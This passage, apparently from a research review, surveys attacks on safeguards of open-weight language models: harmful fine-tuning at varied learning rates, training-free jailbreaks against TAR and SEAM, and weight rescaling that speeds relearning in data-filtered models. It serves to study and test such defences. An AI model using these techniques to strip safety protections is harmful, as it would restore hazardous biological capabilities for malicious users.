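where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average score on three general tests. Their measure, the tamper resistance integral, is in effect the average of this product over the attack. A model that gets 70% of the hazardous questions wrong and 60% of the general ones right would score 0.42.

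TAR came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. It scored 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability. Both scores look odd. Guessing on four-choice questions gives a safety score of 0.75, so a model that reaches 0.917 must often fail to give a usable answer. The formatting problem that Hossain and colleagues found may partly explain this.

The integral also falls when the attacker's model collapses, even though the attacker has then gained nothing and Tamirisa and colleagues would count that as a success for the defence. The top-ranked model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, has no special defence. The best of the three defended models, which used latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, while an unprotected Llama of the same size scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The integral is more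 useful for checking whether a defence has ruined the model than for ranking resistance.

### Letting the attack run on

A developer has to finish the defence before release, while an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defences and concluded that each relies on the attacker being limited in some way. Some protect against small changes to the weights or to the model's internal activity. Others scramble the representations that exist at release, simulate a short attack, or tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. None of the defences maintains its protection once training moves the weights beyond the conditions it was built for.

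They tested this prediction by applying six defences to four open-weight chat models and attacking each combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They kept the attack itself fixed, with three passes through the harmful data, so that a cleverer attack could not explain the result. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. These models start out nearly harmless, so a rise alone shows little, but the average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six protected models ended within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

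The results varied. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout the attack on one of the four models, Zephyr-7B. VAA trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights and focuses on the examples the model handles worst. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which is the aim of a self-destructing defence.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zloczower and colleagues tested that last case, an attacker who tries to make the model harmful while preserving its abilities. SEAM's developers had left this kind of attack to future work. The average harmful-response rate rose for every defence on every model, by between 0.20 and 0.74. General ability hardly fell, even for the two defences designed to make it collapse. SEAM was not among the six defences they tested, but those two rely on the same idea.

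### Attacks without training

Resistance to fine-tuning is of limited use if an attacker can get harmful answers more easily by another method. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known attacks that involve no gradient descent. On one set of harmful requests, the more effective attack raised the success rate against an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 13% to 85%. Against the SEAM defense the rate rose from 2% to 73%, and against the TAR defense it rose from 5% to 26%. On the other two sets, the success rate against SEAM exceeded 90%.

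TAR held up better, although it is hard to say by how much. On one of those sets, the attack's success rate against it is 33% in one of the paper's tables and 77% in another. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which overstates the attacker's success. But a search over ten variants, chosen with the help of a separate set of requests, kept about 85% of the full success rate on average.

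*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar pattern in three open models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. It finds large increases in harmful answers without any change to the weights.

TAR and SEAM are meant to resist only fine-tuning. Other attacks still matter for a refusal safeguard, because the model still has the knowledge and an attacker only needs the model to answer. A safeguard that really removed the knowledge would leave these attacks nothing to recover, but Qi and colleagues' results suggest that TAR and RepNoise do not remove it.

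### What defenders can say in reply

Some defenders never promised an unbreakable model, and a defence can be useful even if it only makes attacks harder. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may make some attacks harder, and that protection against accidental damage is useful in itself. Hossain and colleagues' results support this. They weakened one of their attacks to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. On Qwen3-8B, one of the defences, Booster, then cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

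Another reply is that the methods are still new. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attributes earlier failures to simulated attacks that were too short. It describes a way to reuse a simulated attack over many defensive steps, which makes longer simulations practical. This may well raise the number of attack steps a model can withstand. But Zloczower and colleagues' objection still applies, because the attacker sees the finished defence and can then train for longer than the simulation did.

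Some later defences also do better on particular tests. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), the attacker removes parts of the network linked to safety instead of fine-tuning it. With triple the original budget, the attack succeeded 25% to 39% of the time on four protected models, compared with 71% to 81% on the unprotected ones. On the protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the larger budget raised the success rate from 11% to 25%, but most of the increase came early and the rate then levelled off. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about resistance to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues reduced the success of their own attacks by 10% to 20% by including one of those attacks in the defensive training.

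### Do resistant weights exist?

These failures fit two explanations. Resistant weights may not exist near a useful model, because a short, easy stretch of training can make any such model harmful. Or they may exist, but current methods can't find them.

The first explanation has considerable support. Much of what makes a model good at biology also helps it learn virology, so training for usefulness and training for resistance may push the same weights in opposite directions. That would explain TAR's large loss of general ability. Some theory also supports this explanation. Rosati and colleagues cite work suggesting that bad local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck at a high loss, are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. They add that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many new tasks. In the earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues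 went further and conjectured that if a model still contains a harmful capability, an attacker can always get around a defence that only blocks access to it.

But the same passage in Rosati and colleagues' paper also supports the second explanation. They write that even where bad minima exist, finding them is computationally intractable, in which case we should expect a long run of failed defences. The searches have also been crude, since TAR simulated only short attacks and relied on a rough approximation. When Tamirisa and colleagues added an attack similar to one they had missed, the new model largely withstood the missed attack, so the first search could have found weights that resisted it if it had included a similar attack.

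A model can also be made to resist ordinary fine-tuning while its outputs stay nearly the same. SpecDef, a rescaling method from Rosati and colleagues, does this, and it made training break down at every learning rate they tried. However, an attacker who understands the method can undo it, so it is still an open question whether any useful weights can resist an attacker who knows how they were made.

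The experiments can't settle which explanation is right, because each successful attack rules out only one setting of the weights. The first explanation is true if every useful setting is vulnerable to some low-compute attack, and the second is true if at least one useful setting resists all such attacks. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, and researchers have attacked perhaps a few dozen protected models.

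That would still be strong evidence if the methods were likely to find resistant weights wherever they existed, but nobody has shown that they are. The failures also aren't independent, because nearly all of these methods start from the same few families of chat models, make fairly small changes by gradient descent, and are designed for a limited attacker. If they all miss resistant weights for the same reason, twenty failures may be little more evidence than five.

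TAR reduces a model's general ability, but a better method might reduce it less, so this loss doesn't settle the question either. SpecDef causes almost no loss, although it resists only attackers who don't undo the defense.

Even a defence that survived every test would leave the question open. TAR, for example, survived most of its developers' attacks but failed when other people reran some of the same attacks. Settling the question would require a proof, either that a particular useful model resists every affordable attack or that any model with a certain level of general ability must learn the harmful task quickly.

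## The view that resistance has to come from pretraining

Nearly all the defences that failed in independent tests were applied to a finished model that already had the knowledge an attacker wanted. Some researchers think this is why they failed. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. If so, safeguards added at the end of training are the first thing an attacker's fine-tuning removes, and developers who want to keep a capability out of a model durably have to prevent the model from learning it.

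This view holds that safeguards added after pretraining are fragile and that knowledge left out of pretraining is slow to add later. These claims need separate evidence because the first could be true and the second false. For example, fine-tuning could easily remove a model's refusals and also quickly teach it the virology left out of pretraining.

### Fragility and the amount of data

The claim about fragility has some theory behind it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a program for compressing text. Predicting and compressing are equivalent, because text that is predicted well can be stored in a shorter code. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model on a dataset therefore teaches it to compress that dataset.

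Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ (which trains the model to behave as its makers intend), and a still smaller dataset D₃ for later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how large D₁ and D₂ remain after compression, adjusted so that the two are comparable. Lower values are better. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. The theorem is that, while l is small,

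dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 < dγ₂/dl

Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As the later fine-tuning grows, the model gets worse at compressing the alignment data roughly k times as fast as it gets better at compressing the pretraining data. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

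To test the idea, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved each model at three points during training, and collected answers from every saved version. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (back). Training back gave a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

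In another experiment, closer to an attack, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with longer pretraining.

These results support the claim that safeguards added late are fragile, but they don't fit the spring analogy well, because more safe training should make the weak spring stiffer. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to the model having moved further from its pretrained state. The theorem also doesn't show that the most recent training is undone first. It treats the three datasets as a single pool, so its result depends on the amount of data in each, not the order of training. Alignment data usually comes late and is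 scarce, so it is hard to tell from ordinary models which of the two causes the fragility.

### Fragility and curvature

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, which is puzzling. A model with billions of weights can change in billions of directions, and safety seems to depend on only a few of them, so training on mathematics ought to miss them almost every time. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that a safeguard must nevertheless decay when three conditions hold:

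1. Low-rank sensitivity: the safeguard depends on a small number of directions in which the weights can move, and small moves along them do a lot of damage.
2. Initial orthogonality: fine-tuning starts out at nearly a right angle to those directions, so it looks safe.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss turns, and this turning pushes the weights into the sensitive directions.

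Let g be the gradient at the start of fine-tuning. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

where (∇g)g describes how the gradient changes along the way. Because of initial orthogonality, the part that grows with t barely touches the sensitive directions. Because of curvature coupling, the part that grows with t² does. The damage is proportional to the square of the distance moved along those directions, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

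The proof covers only the early part of training, and in its simplest form it assumes that the original model meets its makers' aims perfectly. In experiments on two small models, Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure curvature coupling, which would take too much computation, or test the fourth-power law. The increase in harmfulness varied widely. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With parameter-efficient fine-tuning on the same problems, Llama scored 1.10.

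A deliberate attacker hardly needs this mechanism, because training directly against a safeguard moves the weights along the sensitive directions from the first step.

Neither theory directly addresses the claim that models are slow to learn knowledge that was left out of pretraining. Elasticity predicts that a model will return to what it learned in pretraining, and the curvature account explains how a model loses something it has. A model that never saw dangerous material has no dangerous knowledge to return to, but it might still learn the material quickly when someone supplies it.

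### Leaving documents out

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Earlier open studies of filtering had used models with fewer than 2 billion.

Their filter has two stages. The first uses a list of indicative terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to WMDP-Bio. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples was then run on the rest, and those it identified as being about the unwanted subjects were removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

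The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality and specialised material. For the strictest filtering, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

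The comparison models were pretrained on unfiltered data. Some had no protection, and others had circuit breaking, which adds a small set of weights to a finished model and trains them to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was hard to run reliably. Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering on the fill-in version, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering caused no visible loss of general ability.

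The main attack fine-tuned each model for two passes over 24,453 documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were clearly the most resistant. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Testing stopped at 10,000 steps, so the results don't show how the models would respond to more fine-tuning.

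Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Such text teaches a model little about bioweapons, so the circuit-broken model must still have had most of the knowledge. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, whereas circuit breaking only blocks access to it.

### What filtering does not stop

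A model that lacks a fact can still use it when the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no model, including those with both protections, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and supplied the abstracts. The practical harm may be limited where the information is easy to find, because someone who can look up a paper for the model can also read it.

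Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour, which makes it a poor way to protect refusals. Other teams removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, whereas being rude or complying with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge.

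Teaching the model falsehoods didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents to contain errors and mixed the results into the later part of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

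### The filtered model at a higher learning rate

O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks at one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in the learning-rate sweep that broke TAR and the other trained-in defences. Its WMDP-Bio score started at 40.8%. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the score had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% in about 126 steps. There are no results at lower rates, because even the unfiltered version does not learn effectively there.

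At the higher rate, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR and over twelve times as long as an unprotected Llama. These comparisons are rough because the filtered model differs in architecture and pretraining from the Llama models in the rest of the sweep. Even so, 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000, and 60% is higher than the just over 50% that the unfiltered version scored after pretraining.

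Part of the gap may come from the test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used their own versions, which guard against such shortcuts. The learning rate probably matters too, as it did for every other defence in the sweep, and rescaling the filtered model's weights also changes the result. The figure of 10,000 steps comes from one attack and one set of tests, so it doesn't show how many steps the best attack would need.

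### Filtering single tokens

If a document about cheese contains one sentence on food poisoning, removing the whole document discards useful text, but keeping it leaves in some of the unwanted material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

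To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and picked out about 600 related to medicine. They used these features to label a sample of text, then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample to label the full dataset. They then tried loss masking, in which the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them, and removal, in which a blank placeholder replaces each medical token.

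At the same loss on medical text, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did. It also became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

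The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and the resistance to fine-tuning was far smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss, using the learning rate that got it there fastest. At 1.8 billion weights, removal required about 13 times as many tokens as the unlearning method RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The figure for document filtering is much smaller than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported, though the subjects, models and measures of success all differ.

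The experiments also eased the worry that a model ignorant of a subject may not recognise it well enough to refuse to discuss it. After identical training in refusing health questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy because the model only has to tell unfamiliar material from familiar. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

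### Filtering in protein models

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and later tried to add back what the models had missed.

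Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, and this effect grew with model size. Performance on other sequences was almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every size. For the 3-billion-weight model, this took at most about 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its pretraining, and cost under 80 dollars.

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning, because they had a larger gap to close, even though they learned more from each step. Rathi and Radford had found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. The two results may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave more to larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination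 of size and filter, so their trend is uncertain.

Related data that the filter had allowed could partly make up for the missing data. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins improved its predictions for viral proteins enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

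### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filtered model receives no training signal about the missing subject, so its readiness to learn that subject depends on whatever the remaining text has taught it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to push against such learning. They too used medicine as the stand-in. They first removed the most medical documents from the pretraining data, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of what they had removed. Gradient ascent is gradient descent in reverse, so it raises the loss. In its simplest form, the step is

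θ ← θ + cη·∇L_med(θ)

where L_med is the loss on the medical documents, η is the current pretraining learning rate and c, usually 5, sets the strength.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on similar papers matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. In the table, RMU means unlearning applied to the filtered model after pretraining, with as many medical tokens as DETER used.

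| Weights | Filtering alone | RMU after filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Only DETER gained much from scale. At the largest size, its general loss was almost the same as without filtering, and it damaged biology performance a little more than document filtering did but less than token filtering did. The comparison across sizes is imperfect because the largest model used a weaker setting (c = 3) and the token filter removed more text at that size.

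The factor of 20 is relative to a very low base. The largest model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so the 2.09 million tokens needed to overcome DETER were about 0.01% of its pretraining data, or perhaps fifteen to twenty novels. Matching the loss on medical papers may also be easier than regaining medical knowledge, since a model can lower that loss partly by learning the papers' style.

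For this reason, the results on medical questions matter more, and DETER's advantage on those questions was less durable. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attacks on their two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining. DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout, but by the end it did no better than token filtering. Token filtering also caught up sooner in the larger model, which is a reason not to assume that DETER's lead will keep growing with scale. Combining the methods might do better, but Glarou and Jaggi haven't tried it.

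Some of the design choices bear on why earlier defences failed. When training TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising entropy worked better than raising the ordinary loss. Glarou and Jaggi compared plain gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary loss, with maximum entropy and five other alternatives in their smallest model. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. They also found that a high medical loss at release is a poor guide to resistance. When ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the medical loss was far higher, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of an attack.

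The timing of suppression complicates the idea that fine-tuning first undoes whatever a model learned last. Models became more resistant when Glarou and Jaggi started suppression 60% of the way through pretraining than when they started it at the beginning, with the same number of suppression steps. The factor over filtering alone rose from 4.1 to 6.8 at 224 million weights and from 13.5 to 16 at 521 million, although biology performance suffered more. RMU, which began only after pretraining ended, never raised the factor above 1.5. So suppression can start late in pretraining and still last, perhaps because ordinary pretraining continues alongside it and repairs the damage to everything else. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organise it in a way that makes it slower to recover.

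## Whether removing knowledge guarantees slow relearning

Filtering and suppression slowed relearning in experiments, but an experiment covers only the attacks that someone ran, while a guarantee would have to cover every attack in a stated family. Removing all information about the harmful material before release doesn't provide such a guarantee, even though an attacker who has to teach the model everything might be expected to need many updates. Rosati and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a model can contain no such information, by either of two strict definitions, and still learn the harmful task in one step.

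### Two measures of what a model contains

Both definitions use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities U and V,

I(U; V) = H(U) − H(U | V)

where H(U) is the uncertainty about U, in bits, and H(U | V) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows V. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. If a witness always reports the toss correctly, the mutual information between the toss and the report is one bit. If the witness answers at random, it is zero.

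One definition of knowledge removal uses the mutual information between the weights and the excluded data. Suppose developers draw some harmful documents at random from a large supply, add them to a safe dataset and train a model. If a different draw would have led to different weights, the weights contain information about the draw. If a filter removes every harmful document before training, the draw has no effect on the weights, so the mutual information is zero. This only means that the weights are independent of those particular documents, and the safe data may still teach the model much of what it needs for the harmful task. Similarly, in protein models, data on non-viral proteins made up for part of the missing viral data.

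The other definition requires the mutual information I(Y; Z) between the correct answer, Y, and the model's internal representation of the question, Z, to be zero. In that case, no method of reading the representation can predict the answer better than knowing how common each answer is. Unlearning would ideally achieve this. It is a much stronger condition than the failure of a particular probe, since a better probe might still find the answer.

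### The same information with different steps

A function-preserving rescaling of a model's weights doesn't change its outputs. The rescaled weights also contain exactly as much information about the training data as before, because anyone can convert them back. But gradient descent moves the rescaled weights differently.

Write the rescaling as a matrix A, so that the new weights are Aθ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the new weights is A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Converting the resulting step back to the original weights multiplies it by A⁻¹. Training the rescaled network is therefore equivalent to training the original with the rule

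θ ← θ − ηP∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ

Suppose A multiplies one block of weights by α and divides another by α. P then divides the steps of the first block by α² and multiplies those of the second by α². With α = 8, this has the same effect as lowering the first block's learning rate by a factor of 64 and raising the second's by the same factor.

Language models contain such pairs of blocks in every attention layer. The layer calculates how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a list of numbers called a query by another called a key. Multiplying the weights that produce queries by α and dividing those that produce keys by α leaves every product the same. Rosati and colleagues rescaled a language model with 14 million weights in this way, using six values of α between 1/4 and 8. Its outputs at release did not measurably change, but it took between 865 and 1,825 steps to memorise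 the same 128 arbitrary pairings, depending on α.

They also rescaled a copy of BERT-tiny that had unlearned two categories of news story. With α = 32, relearning the categories took 25 steps instead of 280. This comparison used one random seed. Both versions learned fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

A guarantee based on information is therefore subject to the limit that applies to any property rescaling leaves intact: it must hold even for the version that learns fastest. If γ is the amount of information in the released model and B(γ) the number of updates that the guarantee promises, then for a given attack

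B(γ) ≤ the smallest τ(θ′) among all rescaled versions θ′

where τ is the recovery time. This ceiling would do little harm if the fastest version of every model without harmful information were still slow.

### No information and one step

Rosati and colleagues show that relearning can be fast even after knowledge is removed. Their network amounts to the earlier two-weight example, abx, with b fixed at 1. The makers release it with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input, which gives no information about the correct answer, x. As before, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes a to 1, where the loss is zero.

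The same network can also contain zero information about the excluded data. Suppose it has a separate weight for a useful task, that weight is trained only on safe data, and a stays at 0 throughout. The released weights are then independent of any harmful data, and the useful ability survives the attack because the attack changes only a. If a guarantee covers this network and this attack, and relies only on how much information the weights contain about the excluded data, it cannot ensure that relearning takes more than one update. Requiring slow relearning only on average, or with high probability, doesn't help, because the attack takes one update whichever data the developers drew.

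The network learns so quickly because its input already contains the answer, and the released weight multiplies it by zero. The same thing can happen in a larger network that computes useful features φ(x) and whose last layer outputs Wφ(x) + b. An unlearning method could set W to zero. The output is then the same for every input, so it contains no information about the answer. But the effect of a given small change in W on the output depends only on φ(x), which is as informative as before.

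Rosati and colleagues built a version of this on a language model with 160 million weights, which they kept fixed. Its final layers sorted news stories into four categories, and they set one of those layers, A, to zero so that the released output contained no information about the category. They then trained only A, after multiplying the features it received by a scale s. The median run reached 70% accuracy in one step with s = 1, 11 steps with s = 0.125, and 306 steps with s = 0.02. With s at 0.015 or below, no run reached 70% within 500 steps.

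Training at scale s is exactly equivalent to training at scale 1 with the learning rate multiplied by s². For any s above zero, an attacker can therefore make the slow versions match the one-step result by dividing the learning rate by s². Models with identical outputs and no information about the answer can appear either defenceless or highly resistant, depending on the learning rate, which the attacker controls.

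These examples rule out a guarantee based on information alone, but they are not evidence that a large model would relearn virology quickly. Sorting news stories is easy for a model that already understands English. But a question about a virus often doesn't contain its own answer, so a model that has never seen the relevant fact has to get it from the attacker's data. Filtering may be useful for this reason. To guarantee slow relearning, though, one would have to show that the model lacks whatever makes the task easy to learn, and neither measure of information shows that.

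### Training order

Information can also stay fixed while the order of training changes the recovery time. Take the one-weight network that outputs θ, start it at 0, and train it on ten examples with a learning rate of 0.5. Nine are safe examples with the target 0. The tenth is harmful, and its target is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If k safe examples follow the harmful one, the final weight is

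θ = η(1 − η)ᵏ · Y

where η is the learning rate and Y the harmful target. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine safe examples shrink the weight to about 0.001 or −0.001. Either way, its sign reveals the harmful target, so the weight contains one full bit of information about it.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the network on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss is below 0.01. This takes 12 steps if the example came last and 19 if it came first. If a filter had removed the example, the weight would be 0 and contain no information, and the attack would also take 19 steps. The network trained on the example first is therefore exactly as resistant here as the filtered one, even though it retains all the information.

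The result depends on storing the weight precisely. After enough later training, a real computer would round the weight to zero and lose the information. The order also affects how far the weight starts from the target but not how quickly it moves, though in a deep network it could affect both.

Rosati and colleagues tested the effect of order in the model with 160 million weights by moving a fixed block of target training to different points in a longer stream of ordinary text. The model generally relearned the target task faster when the block had come later. Relearning time for sorting news stories dropped sharply when the block was near the end of the stream, while the effect was smaller for generating text. They did not measure mutual information in these models.

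Two suggested causes of fragility in late safeguards are the small amount of alignment data and its position at the end of training. This experiment changed the position but not the amount, so order seems to matter in its own right.

### Rescaling the filtered model

The most contentious result concerns the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on 1,173 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, and kept the other 100 for testing. Each attack made one pass through the training questions, four at a time, for a total of 293 updates. They ran each attack with three random seeds, which changed the order of the questions.

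Before some of the attacks, they rescaled the query and key weights in every layer, using α = 8 to make the filtered model learn faster and α = 1/24 to make the unfiltered one learn more slowly. This took a single pass over the weights, with no data or training. The table gives average accuracy after the attack and the median number of updates needed to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions.

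| Model | α | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered model in its released form. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made it more resistant than the filtered one had been before rescaling, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance results reported for filtering are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that they came from how the released weights were scaled. The evidence supports only the more limited claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that these runs cast doubt on missing information as the sole cause.

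Accuracy on the held-out questions is the better test of regained knowledge, because the model has practised on the training questions. Rescaling reduced the held-out gap between the two models from 14.7 points to 6. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because there were only 100 questions and scores varied by several points between seeds.

A more serious problem is that nobody tried to speed up the unfiltered model. By Rosati and colleagues' own argument, a fair comparison would use each model's fastest scaling, but they ran only the four combinations in the table. Queries and keys play similar roles, so α = 1/24 is roughly the same kind of change as α = 8, but three times as large. A moderate rescaling might therefore have helped the unfiltered model too, and the gap would then have reopened. Slowing the unfiltered model shows that rescaling can imitate the effect of filtering, but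 this doesn't establish that rescaling explains it.

The attack also used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate. A different rate might have suited the filtered model better without rescaling. Many attackers use Adam, an update rule that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Under Adam, rescaling by α would change the effective learning rates by a factor of roughly α instead of α², so rescaling would probably have a smaller effect.

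Even without rescaling, the filtered model took only 25 updates longer than the unfiltered one to reach 60% accuracy. Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy every 25 updates, so this is the smallest delay they could have recorded. O'Brien and colleagues found strong resistance to a very different attack, which used up to 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers, and nobody has repeated that attack on a rescaled model.

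Training on the test's own questions may also narrow the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models without teaching much biology, because a model that practises on 1,172 of them may learn how their writers phrase correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other language models could all answer 405 of the WMDP-Bio questions from the answer choices alone. Before any attack, the unfiltered model got 73.3% of these guessable questions right and the filtered model 49.1%. On the remaining questions, they scored 43.2% and 34.7%. The guessable third of the test therefore accounts for more than half of the overall gap. Repeating the rescaling test on the remaining questions would help to show whether the model relearned biology or learned to guess.

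Despite these weaknesses, the result matters to anyone relying on filtering. A free edit raised the filtered model's post-attack held-out score by almost nine points, to about the level the unfiltered model reached on the full test before any attack. An attacker can benefit from the edit without knowing whether the original resistance came from missing knowledge or from scaling.

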